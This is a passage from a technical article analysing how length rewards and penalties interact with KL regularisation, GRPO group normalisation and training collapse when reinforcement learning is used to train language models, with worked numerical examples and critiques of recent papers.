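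Real training can also fail to reach the filtered model, because a neural network can't represent every possible distribution. Training has to settle for one the network can represent, and Dymetman argues that a very small β then favours the wrong one. His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate distribution is valid 93% of the time and keeps the three valid outputs in their original proportions. The other is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once β falls below about 0.064, the repetitive candidate scores higher, because the extra five points of validity outweigh its larger KL penalty. With a length band, such a generator would reliably hit the range by writing much the same text again and again.

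Without a KL penalty, as in *DAPO*, the formula no longer applies. The objective is then maximized by putting all probability on the outputs with the highest C + λS. If several outputs inside a band tie for the highest value, a generator that always produces the same one scores as well as a generator that produces all of them. *DAPO* and similar recipes still start from a varied generator, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to maximizing expected reward, an effect that a KL penalty can only counteract.

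GRPO departs from the formula in another way, even with a KL penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that when rewards are binary, group normalisation makes GRPO's optimum also depend on how often the previous version of the generator succeeded. The probabilities in the table are therefore best read as showing the direction and shape of each term's effect, not as forecasts of the lengths in a particular run.

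### The price of a token

Suppose a linear length bonus adds c to the reward for each token, and each token of padding lowers the task reward by q. Adding n tokens of padding to an output then changes its total reward by n(c − q). Padding raises the total reward if c is larger than q, with more padding raising it further, and lowers it if c is smaller. Similarly, under a length penalty, cutting text raises the total reward wherever a token contributes less to the task reward than the penalty subtracts for it.

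Few texts have a constant q. Adding a second epilogue to a ghost story might barely lower the reward model's score, while adding filler in the middle of a frightening scene would lower it a lot. A length bonus therefore favours adding text where the score is least sensitive to additions, and a length penalty favours removing text whose absence doesn't affect the score.

Within a band, the length term of the reward is constant. At the edge, a single token changes it by λ. The table compares the smaller bonus and the smaller band from the example above. Each number is the largest loss of quality at which padding does not lower the total reward.

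| Padding | Tokens added | Linear bonus | Binary band |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 140 to 150 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| From 100 to 150 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| From 200 to 400 | 200 | 0.040 | 0 |
| From 400 to 800 | 400 | 0.080 | −0.2 |

A 140-token output can enter the band by adding ten tokens of pure filler, which earns it 0.02 per added token, a hundred times what the continuous bonus gives. If each filler token otherwise lowers the reward by 0.001, the bonus never makes padding worthwhile, but the band does for any output up to 200 tokens short of its lower edge. If each filler token lowers the reward by only 0.0001, the bonus makes padding worthwhile at every length, while the band stops doing so once the output reaches 150 tokens. The band also rewards cutting text at its upper edge, where a 510-token output gains 0.2 by losing its last ten tokens, even if they contain the ending.

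By the formula for π*, a band multiplies the probability of every output inside it by the same factor. This creates a sharp drop at the edge but doesn't favour lengths near the edge over those in the middle. Outputs pile up just inside the edge only if there is a second cause, such as a starting model whose usual lengths lie outside the band.

Suppose the usual length is about 100 tokens, and each additional 50 tokens halves an output's probability. A band from 150 to 500 tokens preserves those ratios, so about half of the outputs inside it will have between 150 and 200 tokens. A trainer who chose this band to get texts of about 300 tokens would mostly get shorter ones. A length bias in C can also crowd outputs near either edge. If the usual lengths are already well inside the band and C has no length bias, the formula predicts no crowding at the edges.

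Some length terms combine a per-token reward or penalty with a target length. In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) describe a triangular term for reasoning that rises linearly from zero to its maximum at the target length T, then falls linearly back to zero at 2T. Below the target, it works like a linear bonus in which each extra token adds 1/T of the maximum. They lower the target from 256 tokens to 87 during training, which nearly triples the bonus per token.

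Hammoud and colleagues' alternative gives the maximum length reward to every output up to the target length T, then falls to zero at 2T. Padding a correct ten-token solution therefore doesn't increase its reward. However, a ten-token solution that omits necessary steps also gets the full length reward. Hammoud and colleagues expected this to encourage reasoning that is too short.

### When every rollout misses

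Training may not reach the optimum, because a generator learns only from the outputs it samples. When all of those outputs fall outside a binary band, the length reward doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose the lower edge is 150 tokens and a group contains outputs of 60, 80, 100 and 120 tokens. All four have S = 0, although the 120-token output is much closer to the band than the 60-token one. The advantages then reflect only differences in task reward, so training continues to improve texts of the wrong length.

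How often a group of rollouts misses the band completely depends on p, the share of the starting model's outputs that fall inside the band. If p is 1%, a group of 16 misses it 85% of the time, and a group of 64 misses it 53% of the time. If p is 0.1%, those figures rise to 98% and 94%.

*SIRI* (2025) describes a similar limit for truncation. Truncation works when a group has a correct response below the length cap and at least one response above it, because the update can then reinforce the short correct response and discourage the long one. If every response in the group exceeds the cap, they all get the same reward, even if some are correct.

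Rare hits also limit what the optimum itself can achieve. If P is the share of outputs inside the band at the optimum, and task rewards are equal, then

P/(1 − P) = e^(λ/β) · p/(1 − p)

With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the band multiplies the odds that a text lands inside it by e² = 7.4. This raises the share of texts inside the band from 50% to 88%, as in the four-length example, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. To raise the share from 0.1% to 50%, λ would have to be about 0.69. A text inside the band would then earn a higher total reward than a text outside it that the reward model scored 0.6 higher, and 0.6 could be most of the range of the model's scores.

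Sloping sides help with the missing signal. Under the tolerance band from the first section, S = L/a below the lower edge a, so with a = 150 and λ = 0.2 the four short outputs earn 0.08, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.16. The update can now use the differences in length reward within the group, and each step towards the range increases the reward. The slope also removes the jump in reward at the lower edge, so padding a 140-token output to 150 tokens adds 0.013 to the reward instead of 0.2.

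The drawback is that the slope rewards each added token below the range, here by 0.2/150, or 0.0013, which is more than six times the reward per token under the smaller linear bonus. Padding is worthwhile for any output below the range wherever an added token lowers the rest of the reward by less than that, even if the output would have been too far from a binary band's edge to reach it. Unlike a plain bonus, the slope ends at 150 tokens, so an output can gain at most λ from it.

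Slopes also weaken the separation between outputs inside and outside the range, because an output just outside keeps most of its reward. If the upper slope falls to zero at 1,000 tokens, the tolerance band with weight 0.2 gives the four lengths probabilities of 18.2%, 35.5%, 35.5% and 10.7%. About 29% of outputs are then outside the range, compared with 12% for the binary band of the same weight. Doubling the tolerance band's weight reduces the 29% to about 15%. Past the end of the slope, the reward again doesn't distinguish between lengths. Outputs of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens both get zero, so a generator that starts there needs a wider slope.

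Some recipes use a slope as a warning before a hard limit. *Magistral* (2025), which trains a reasoning model, uses the ramp from *DAPO* this way. Others approximate a slope with steps. *Chart-RVR* (2025), a recipe for answering questions about charts, gives half the length reward at 100 tokens and all of it above a higher threshold. It adopted this change after outputs filled with newlines appeared. Each step is easier to reach than a single distant threshold, but it also adds another point where the reward jumps.

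### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

A slope guides the generator towards a range but also changes which outputs are best. Reinforcement learning has a method that can give guidance without changing the best policy. A policy chooses an action in each state. For a text generator, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards of the form

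F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount that training applies to later rewards, and the potential Φ gives each state a number. Adding F to the ordinary reward is called potential-based shaping. They proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. They also proved that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

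The reason is that the potentials cancel. Moving into a state adds its potential, and leaving the state subtracts it again. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the terms for a sequence that ends after N steps and finds that the total is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The start state s₀ is the prompt, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every output. The end state s_N differs between outputs, so the guarantee requires Φ(s_N) = 0. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the first ending score higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both end potentials to zero solves the problem.

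Ordinary length terms fail this condition. A linear bonus of c per token, with no discounting, is the same as shaping with a potential of c times the number of tokens so far, since each new token raises the potential by c. At the end of an output of length L, the potential is cL. To qualify for the guarantee, it would have to drop to zero, which would mean subtracting the whole bonus on the final step, and a linear bonus doesn't do this. A band also fails the condition, because outputs inside it end with a length reward of λ and outputs outside it end with none.

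*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards that language models write for other learning systems, distinguishes one-time bonuses from per-step bonuses, a distinction that fits length bands and continuous length rewards well. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, although it can still change which behaviour is best. A bonus at every step is more of a problem because it can favour longer sequences or a delayed ending.

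A length term that falls outside the guarantee isn't necessarily a mistake. If a user wants 800 words, the length term should change the best policy. Potential-based shaping is relevant when length is only a hint that might speed up learning.

*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a use for a network that predicts how much text remains. Its prediction for n remaining tokens is −(1 − γⁿ), which is close to −1 when there is a long way to go and rises towards 0 at the end. With γ = 0.99, the potential is −0.63 with 100 tokens to go and −0.39 with 50. A token that cuts the expected remainder from 100 to 50, perhaps by starting the last scene of a story, earns 0.24, while one that raises it from 50 to 100, perhaps by opening a subplot, loses 0.23. By the end of the story, these gains and losses cancel except for the constant −Φ(s₀).

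Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the predictor fixed during training because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the generator. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) is more permissive, citing a 2012 proof that covers potentials that change over time. The two positions are compatible as long as training subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on entering it. If the network is updated in between, the two numbers may differ, and then they don't cancel.

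Zhang and colleagues haven't trained a generator this way, and the method wouldn't help with basic GRPO. Every complete output for the same prompt has the same total shaping reward, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The method could help only with an algorithm that assigns different advantages to tokens in the same output.

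## How group-normalised training changes the strength of a length term

If all rollouts for a prompt have the same task reward, their total rewards differ only because of the length term. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which scales them to unit variance however small the length term's weight λ is.

Suppose the generator solves a problem four times, in 900, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, and the length term is a linear penalty of λ per token. The shortest rollout's reward is 100λ above the mean. The lengths have a standard deviation of 70.7 tokens, so the rewards have a standard deviation of 70.7λ. The shortest rollout's advantage is therefore 100λ/(70.7λ) = 1.41 because λ cancels out.

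| Tokens | Linear penalty, any weight | Band from 500 to 2,000 | Band from 950 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |
| 1,100 | −1.41 | 0 | +0.58 |

The cancellation isn't exact, because implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, a penalty of 0.0001 per token still gives the shortest rollout an advantage of 1.39, but a penalty a hundred times weaker gives it only 0.59.

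The wide band gives every rollout the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. Raising its lower edge to 950 puts the shortest rollout outside, and the band then affects training too. Normalisation also cancels out the band's weight, so a reward of 0.01 for being inside has the same effect as a reward of 1.

### Uniform and mixed groups

For R = C + λS, Li and colleagues write the advantage as

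A = [(C − mean C) + λ(S − mean S)] / √(σ_C² + λ²σ_S² + 2λ·cov(C, S))

where σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations of the task reward and the length term within the group. When C is constant, this becomes (S − mean S)/σ_S. When C varies, λ matters again. Take a penalty of 0.0001 per token and a group with two correct rollouts of 900 and 1,100 tokens and two wrong ones of 1,000. The correct rollouts get advantages of +1.02 and +0.98. The 200 tokens between them make a difference of 0.04, compared with 2.83 when all four rollouts are correct. The same penalty is about 70 times as strong in the uniform group.

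Groups in which all rollouts have the same outcome become more common as the generator improves. If each rollout has a 70% chance of being correct, this happens in 0.3% of groups of 16. At 95% the figure is 44%, and at 99% it is 85%. A length penalty that hardly matters early in training can therefore dominate the updates later, even if its weight stays the same.

Li and colleagues got results consistent with this when they tested a penalty on correct answers that depends on length relative to the group, with weights of 0.01 and 0.2. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, outputs averaged 5,788 tokens with ordinary GRPO, 1,349 with the smaller weight and 1,265 with the larger one, so increasing the weight shortened outputs only slightly further. Accuracy still depended on the weight. It was 87.2% without the penalty, 76.0% with the smaller weight and 60.5% with the larger one,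 so cancellation can't fully explain the results.

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce *APR*, a method for cutting repeated checks out of reasoning, and note that normalisation cancels the penalty's coefficient in groups where every rollout is correct. They train with *DAPO*, which discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. The filter must use the task reward alone, because a linear penalty makes the total reward vary in almost every group. Discarding all-correct groups also means that the penalty doesn't shorten answers to problems the generator always solves, where shortening is probably safest.

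A reward model seldom gives four stories the same score, but close scores cause a similar problem. If lengths have a standard deviation of 300 words and the penalty is 0.0001 per word, the length term has a standard deviation of 0.03. That is small next to the spread of 0.25 among the four ghost stories in the first section. But if a later version of the generator writes four stories whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, length contributes three times as much spread as quality. Such small differences in score may also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error of GRPO's normalized update is inversely proportional to reward variance.

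### Runs that collapsed

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why length penalties sometimes ruin a reasoning model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of 16 and varying only the reward. A correct answer earned 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. A wrong answer earned 0 plus a length term with a weight w of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. Every output in a valid format also earned 1.

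The w = 0 setting, which is correctness gating, was run with two random seeds. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and mean output tokens. The untrained model scored 88.8% with a mean of 5,553 tokens.

| Step | w = 0, first seed | w = 0, second seed | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
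| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

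All three runs with w above 0 collapsed, and so did one of the two gated runs. Lee and colleagues describe two causes. The first is penalizing the length of wrong answers, which steadily pushes the model towards short reasoning and produces very large updates whenever all 16 answers are wrong. Gating removes this cause. The second is the brevity bonus, which even with gating can shorten correct answers until accuracy fails.

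The gated run that collapsed is strong evidence for the second cause. The evidence for the first is much weaker than the paper suggests. The run with the smallest w collapsed first and the run with the largest w collapsed last, which is odd if w is the cause. The gated run that collapsed also looks almost the same as the run with w = 0.01.

The formula printed for wrong answers, −w(1 − L/8,192), also contradicts the prose and the mathematical analysis, which both assume a penalty that grows with length. The printed penalty shrinks with length. With w = 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets −0.088 and one of 8,000 tokens gets −0.002. If the code matches the printed formula, w was working against the brevity bonus, which would explain why the largest w delayed the collapse. This is a guess, because there is only one run for each of these weights.

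Two published recipes in the comparison raise the same doubt. As printed, the GRPO-LEAD reward gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and the ReCut reward gives −1/L, which again favours long wrong answers. Both runs collapsed. The only listed formula that penalises wrong answers for extra tokens is a plain linear penalty on all outputs, and that run also collapsed, ending at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

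Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six runs that used gating or binary thresholds. That makes 14 runs, but they describe 11 configurations and list nine formulas, none of which is binary.

There is still a good reason not to penalize wrong answers for length. When every answer to a problem is wrong, an ungated linear penalty gives the shortest one a full-size positive advantage, so the update reinforces a wrong answer because it is short. Li and colleagues also saw a collapse when they tried the Kimi k1.5 length reward, which can penalize long wrong answers. They attribute the collapse to the lack of full gating.

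### ACOER and its warning sign

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is called ACOER, for adaptive correct-only efficiency reward. A correct answer of length L earns

1 + α·log(1 + 5(1 − L/B)) / log 6

and a wrong answer earns no length reward. B is 85% of a running average of correct answers' lengths, with a minimum of 512 tokens, so the standard becomes stricter as outputs get shorter. The weight α starts at 0.02. It grows by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5% if accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps.

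As printed, once B is above its minimum, the formula is undefined for any correct answer more than 2% longer than the running average, because the logarithm's argument is zero or negative. The code must handle these cases somehow. Adjusting α can have an effect only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. In a group where every answer is correct, α cancels out like any other weight, so lowering it does not reduce the length pressure.

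ACOER reached 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Training for accuracy alone gave 88.8% with 4,091 tokens, so part of the shortening doesn't need a length reward. One of two seeds also trained successfully with a fixed gated bonus, so a single successful ACOER run can't establish that the adaptive version is more stable.

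A high share of groups with zero reward variance is a practical warning sign of collapse. The share stayed below 35% in stable runs, but in runs that later collapsed it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. These groups produce no update, so they can't cause violent updates. With a gated term, they are mostly groups in which every answer is wrong, and a rise in their number is an early sign that the generator is failing. With a linear term on every output, equally correct answers get the same reward only if they have the same length, and it isn't clear why that would happen in half the groups. I would log all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, to distinguish cases where λ no longer matters from those where learning has stopped.

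### Whether binary terms are immune

As the lengths in a uniform group converge, the rewards' differences from the mean shrink at the same rate as the standard deviation, so the advantage stays bounded. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the violent updates to an advantage that grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. If two rollouts have rewards that differ by d, each reward is d/2 from the mean and the standard deviation is also d/2, so the advantage is always 1 or −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) states that normalisation with two rollouts keeps only the sign of the difference.

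Advantages are limited in larger groups too. Suppose one rollout's reward is d above the mean of a group of G. The deviations of the other G − 1 rewards must sum to −d, and the total squared deviation is smallest when those deviations are equal. The variance is therefore at least d²/(G − 1), so dividing d by the standard deviation gives an advantage of at most √(G − 1). The same limit applies to the size of negative advantages. For a group of 16, it is 3.87.

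From the supposed divergence, Lee and colleagues derive a corollary they call "binary immunity". A threshold penalty is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative with respect to length is zero, and they conclude that the feedback loop can't form. This would be a strong argument for bands, but training never uses that derivative. The policy gradient is

∇E[R] = E[R·∇log π(y|x)]

The reward R only multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability, so R itself does not need a slope. A checker that gives 1 or 0 is as flat as a length band, and generators routinely learn from such checkers.

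A band can produce the largest possible advantage in magnitude. If 16 rollouts are correct and one of them falls outside the band, that one gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26. About 15% of groups contain at least one miss when 1% of outputs miss the band, and 56% do when 5% miss. Reducing the band's weight shrinks these advantages only through the small constant in the denominator.

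*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test. Its experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics with one binary reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, using GRPO with optimiser changes from an earlier recipe, DLER. The length reward was close to its maximum after 100 steps, while correctness dipped. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again and the longest outputs in each batch grew sharply. This differs from the collapse into short answers that Lee and colleagues saw, but it shows that a binary length term doesn't guarantee stable training.

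A length band stops affecting the advantages once every rollout is inside it, whereas a linear penalty keeps favouring shorter answers as long as the lengths differ, even when further shortening would remove necessary steps. Four correct answers of 990, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get the same advantages as the four in the first example, with ±1.41 for the shortest and longest, so a difference of ten tokens now has the effect that a hundred had before. The advantage stays bounded, but the effect of each token of difference grows as the lengths converge.

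Binary rewards also limit how much normalisation can amplify a difference, provided the reward has no other parts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on models that recommend products, calculates that with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. If the reward is instead the share of 40 people who named an item, normalisation can amplify a single person's vote 40-fold. One run with such fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps, though another model trained normally with an added length control. The 1.51 limit doesn't apply to a band added to a task reward with a small λ, because after normalisation the band's differences are tiny in groups with mixed task rewards and full-sized in groups where the task rewards are all equal.

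### Correct answers with negative advantages

Subtracting the group mean can by itself give a correct answer a negative advantage. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and without a length term each has an advantage of 1. A length penalty on correct answers reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, while the wrong answers stay at 0. The mean is now 0.255, which is above the longest correct answer's reward, so that answer's advantage falls to −0.17 and training discourages it.

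Dropping the division wouldn't help, because 0.20 is below the mean with or without it. Gating wouldn't help either, because the penalty in this example is already gated.

When a long correct answer gets a negative advantage, the update changes the generator's general habits as well as its response to that problem. It makes checking a result or trying a second approach less likely on all problems, although these steps may be unnecessary on an easy problem and essential on a hard one. On the original problem, the length penalty arguably has its intended effect, because the long answer gets a negative advantage only when the group contains shorter correct ones. If it were the only correct answer, it would still have the highest reward.

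Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, offer two diagnoses. They call the first one dilution of the length baseline. With a gated penalty of λ per token, a correct answer's advantage before division is

(1 − p) − λ(L − p·L̄)

where p is the share of correct answers and L̄ is their mean length. The formula compares L with p·L̄, although L̄ would be the natural standard. If half the answers are correct and these average 2,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens is 500 above the diluted baseline, so it loses reward for length despite being shorter than most of its correct peers.

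The shift is real but less serious than it sounds, because it is the same for every correct answer in the group and so doesn't affect how they compare with each other. It only reduces their lead over the wrong answers, and dividing by the standard deviation restores much of that lead. If all the correct answers have the same length, it restores the lead completely.

The second diagnosis is that a fixed penalty suits neither easy nor hard problems. Answers to hard problems need longer reasoning, so they lose the most reward. A penalty small enough for hard problems leaves padding in answers to easy ones. The experiments comparing remedies support this diagnosis better than the first.

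### Keeping the weight meaningful

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between the three methods for right-or-wrong rewards. Another remedy, which Liu, Dong and colleagues call GDPO, is to normalize the task reward and the length term separately and then add them with the chosen weights. GDPO also rescales the sums across the whole batch, a step the table below leaves out.

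The table uses the two groups from earlier, with a linear penalty of 0.0001 per token. For separate normalisation, the length term has a weight of 0.1.

| Group | Correct rollout | GRPO | No division | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 900 tokens | +1.41 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| All correct | 1,100 tokens | −1.41 | −0.01 | −0.14 |
| Half correct | 900 tokens | +1.02 | +0.51 | +1.14 |
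| Half correct | 1,100 tokens | +0.98 | +0.49 | +0.86 |

Only in the column without division by the group's standard deviation is λ the same penalty per token in every group. With separate normalisation, the weight sets how much length counts relative to the task, but the size of the length differences still has no effect. A group whose lengths differ by ten tokens can get the same length advantages as one whose lengths differ by a thousand.

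Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation seems to do little harm when the reward is just right or wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on grade-school mathematics, using a model of about a billion parameters. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, scored 52.9% and 54.4% on two seeds, against 52.6% for the standard version. Its average lead is smaller than the gap between its two seeds.

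Removing the division by the group's standard deviation can fail when a reward has several parts. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The model used the correct format 76% of the time when trained with GRPO, 81% with GDPO, and 0% with GRPO without the division, averaged over five runs. A possible reason is that the division normally boosts the small format reward in groups whose outputs are equally correct, the same effect that makes a small length penalty too strong. A trainer who removes the division may therefore need to raise the weights of other small terms.

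In the mathematics experiment, GDPO avoided the late decline in correctness that occurred with GRPO. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit. Cancellation might explain this for GRPO but not for GDPO, which applies the weights after normalisation. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that the generator learns to satisfy the length reward first because it is much easier to obtain. When they gave that reward only for correct answers, changing its weight had a more predictable effect.

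Several methods go further and compare the lengths of correct answers only with each other. Peng and colleagues calculate a length advantage among the correct answers, multiply it by the share of answers that are correct, and subtract the result from the ordinary accuracy advantage, so the pressure on length is strongest on problems the generator nearly always solves. They support their second diagnosis by showing that without this multiplication, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, while accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed.

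Peng and colleagues' test of the first was less convincing. When they calculated the length advantage over all answers, outputs grew from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens on MATH-500 and from 9,616 to 11,111 on AIME. If dilution meant that training penalised correct answers too heavily, shorter outputs would have been more likely. They attribute the increase to a weakened length signal, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument.

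Li, Chen and colleagues propose DRPO, which replaces GRPO's objective. It raises the probability of every correct answer, giving shorter ones more weight, and lowers the probability of wrong answers regardless of length. With a maximum length of 8,000 tokens and the strongest setting they tested, the correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens from their example would get weights of about 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. Even a long correct answer can't get a negative weight.

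On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut mean length by 51% with a 2.6% loss of performance. A gated penalty in RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, cut it by 38% with a 7.1% loss. Each figure is relative to the same method without a length reward. The two objectives differ in other ways, so DRPO's separation of correct from wrong answers may not explain the whole difference in results.

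Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, keep GRPO and calculate a new λ for every group. Their length term is zero for wrong answers and for correct ones up to an estimated best length, and beyond that it subtracts the number of excess tokens. They choose the largest λ at which no correct answer has a negative advantage:

λ = (share of wrong answers) / (mean S − lowest S)

For the six answers in the *DRPO* example, their method sets the best length at 2,000 tokens. S is then 0, −500 and −2,000 for the correct answers and 0 for the wrong ones, with a mean of −417. This makes λ = 0.5/1,583, or about 0.0003. The longest correct answer gets a reward of 0.37, which equals the group's mean, so its advantage is zero and training neither encourages nor discourages it.

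When every answer is correct, the share of wrong answers is zero and so is λ, so cancellation does not arise. Like *DAPO*'s filter, this removes direct length pressure on the easiest problems. Across three benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output still fell from 9,980 to 5,169 tokens, while its average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.9%. With a fixed coefficient, the averages were 3,644 tokens and 57.5%. That version also shortened outputs more, so a smaller fixed coefficient might have closed some of the accuracy gap.

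Most of these methods are unavailable for stories. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to tasks where an answer is right or wrong, and *DRPO* and *SmartThinker* rely on the same distinction. With a reward model, a trainer can skip dividing by the group's standard deviation or normalize the task reward and the length term separately. Multiplying the task reward by a length factor also works with graded scores, but if every story in a group has the same task score, the division still scales up the length differences.

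### Charging every token alike

Even a well-chosen advantage applies to the whole output. If a long correct solution loses 0.3 of its advantage to a length penalty, the step that solves the problem loses as much as the fourth check of the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this credit confounding in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*.

To find the unnecessary part of the reasoning, they first marked places in a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to MATH-500 problems where the next token was especially uncertain. Words like "wait", "maybe" and "check" were common there. They then cut off each solution's reasoning at one of these places and had the model answer from what was left. Removing the last segment cut the number of tokens by 26.8% and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four cut it by 67.4%, but accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Chang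 and colleagues similarly found that in 96% of a smaller model's solutions, the first complete answer in the reasoning was also the final one, so their length penalty applies only to the text after that answer.

Jiang and colleagues use the length of the shortest correct answer in a group as a reference. In longer correct answers, they reduce a token's advantage only if it comes after that length and is among the 10% most uncertain tokens in its output. If the shortest correct answer has 800 tokens, a highly uncertain "wait" at token 1,100 of a longer correct answer loses some of its advantage, while one at token 600 keeps all of it. All other tokens, and all wrong answers, keep the advantages that GRPO gave them. They apply the reduction after normalisation, so the division in that step can't cancel the reduction's weight.

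On four mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's average output length fell from 4,712 to 2,510 tokens, and accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.2%. On MATH-500, the full method scored 91.7% with 2,103 tokens. Penalizing the same number of tokens chosen at random scored 88.5% with 1,734 tokens. Choosing uncertain tokens therefore seems to protect useful reasoning, although the random version also shortened outputs more.

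The method depends on the shortest correct answer being a sensible standard, which Jiang and colleagues admit is doubtful for problems the generator can barely solve. If the shortest correct answer were a lucky guess of 50 tokens, almost everything in a careful solution would count as excess. They also exclude repetitive loops from the method's scope, because a generator that is repeating itself usually assigns high probability to its next token, so the endless ghost story would still need a limit on total length.

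## Experiments that compare bands, steps and continuous rewards

Published comparisons of length terms usually test one complete recipe against another, so they rarely isolate the effect of the term's form. The recipes also differ in the term's weight, the treatment of wrong answers and the reference point for length (a fixed number of tokens, or the lengths of other rollouts).

The runs also tend to end with different output lengths. If one generator scores 57% with 3,000 tokens and another scores 50% with 1,000, the second may have been trained with a better length term that was applied more strongly. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which studies open-ended tasks, avoids this problem by tuning each method to shorten outputs by a similar amount before comparing them. For most other experiments, the best substitute is to compare runs that ended at similar lengths.

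### Four rewards for length alone

*A Comparative Study of Reward Functions in Learning Prompt-based Length Control* (Fujikoshi and Okadome, 2025) is the most direct test of the reward's form. It trained two models of about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it, to summarise news at a requested length. Each prompt gave an exact length, an approximate length, an upper limit, a lower limit or a range, with targets from 50 to 150 words in English. The reward measured only length, so there was no C. Every run used GRPO with groups of four, and only the reward formula changed.

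D is the number of words by which a summary falls outside the permitted range. P applies to "at most" and "more than" requests, and is the number of words by which a permitted summary's distance from the limit exceeds 10% of that limit.

| Reward | Outside the range | Inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 1 |
| Plateau | −D | 0 |
| Linear | −D | −0.5P |
| Exponential | e^(−0.01D) | e^(−0.005P) |

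The binary reward is a binary band, and the plateau is a tolerance band outside which the reward keeps falling. The linear and exponential rewards also vary inside the range, rising towards the limit. For a request of at most 100 words, a 70-word summary has P = 20, and the linear reward gives it −10. A 110-word summary also gets −10, although it exceeds the limit.

This table gives the percentage of test summaries that satisfied the request.

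| Model and language | Untrained | Binary | Plateau | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 34.1 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
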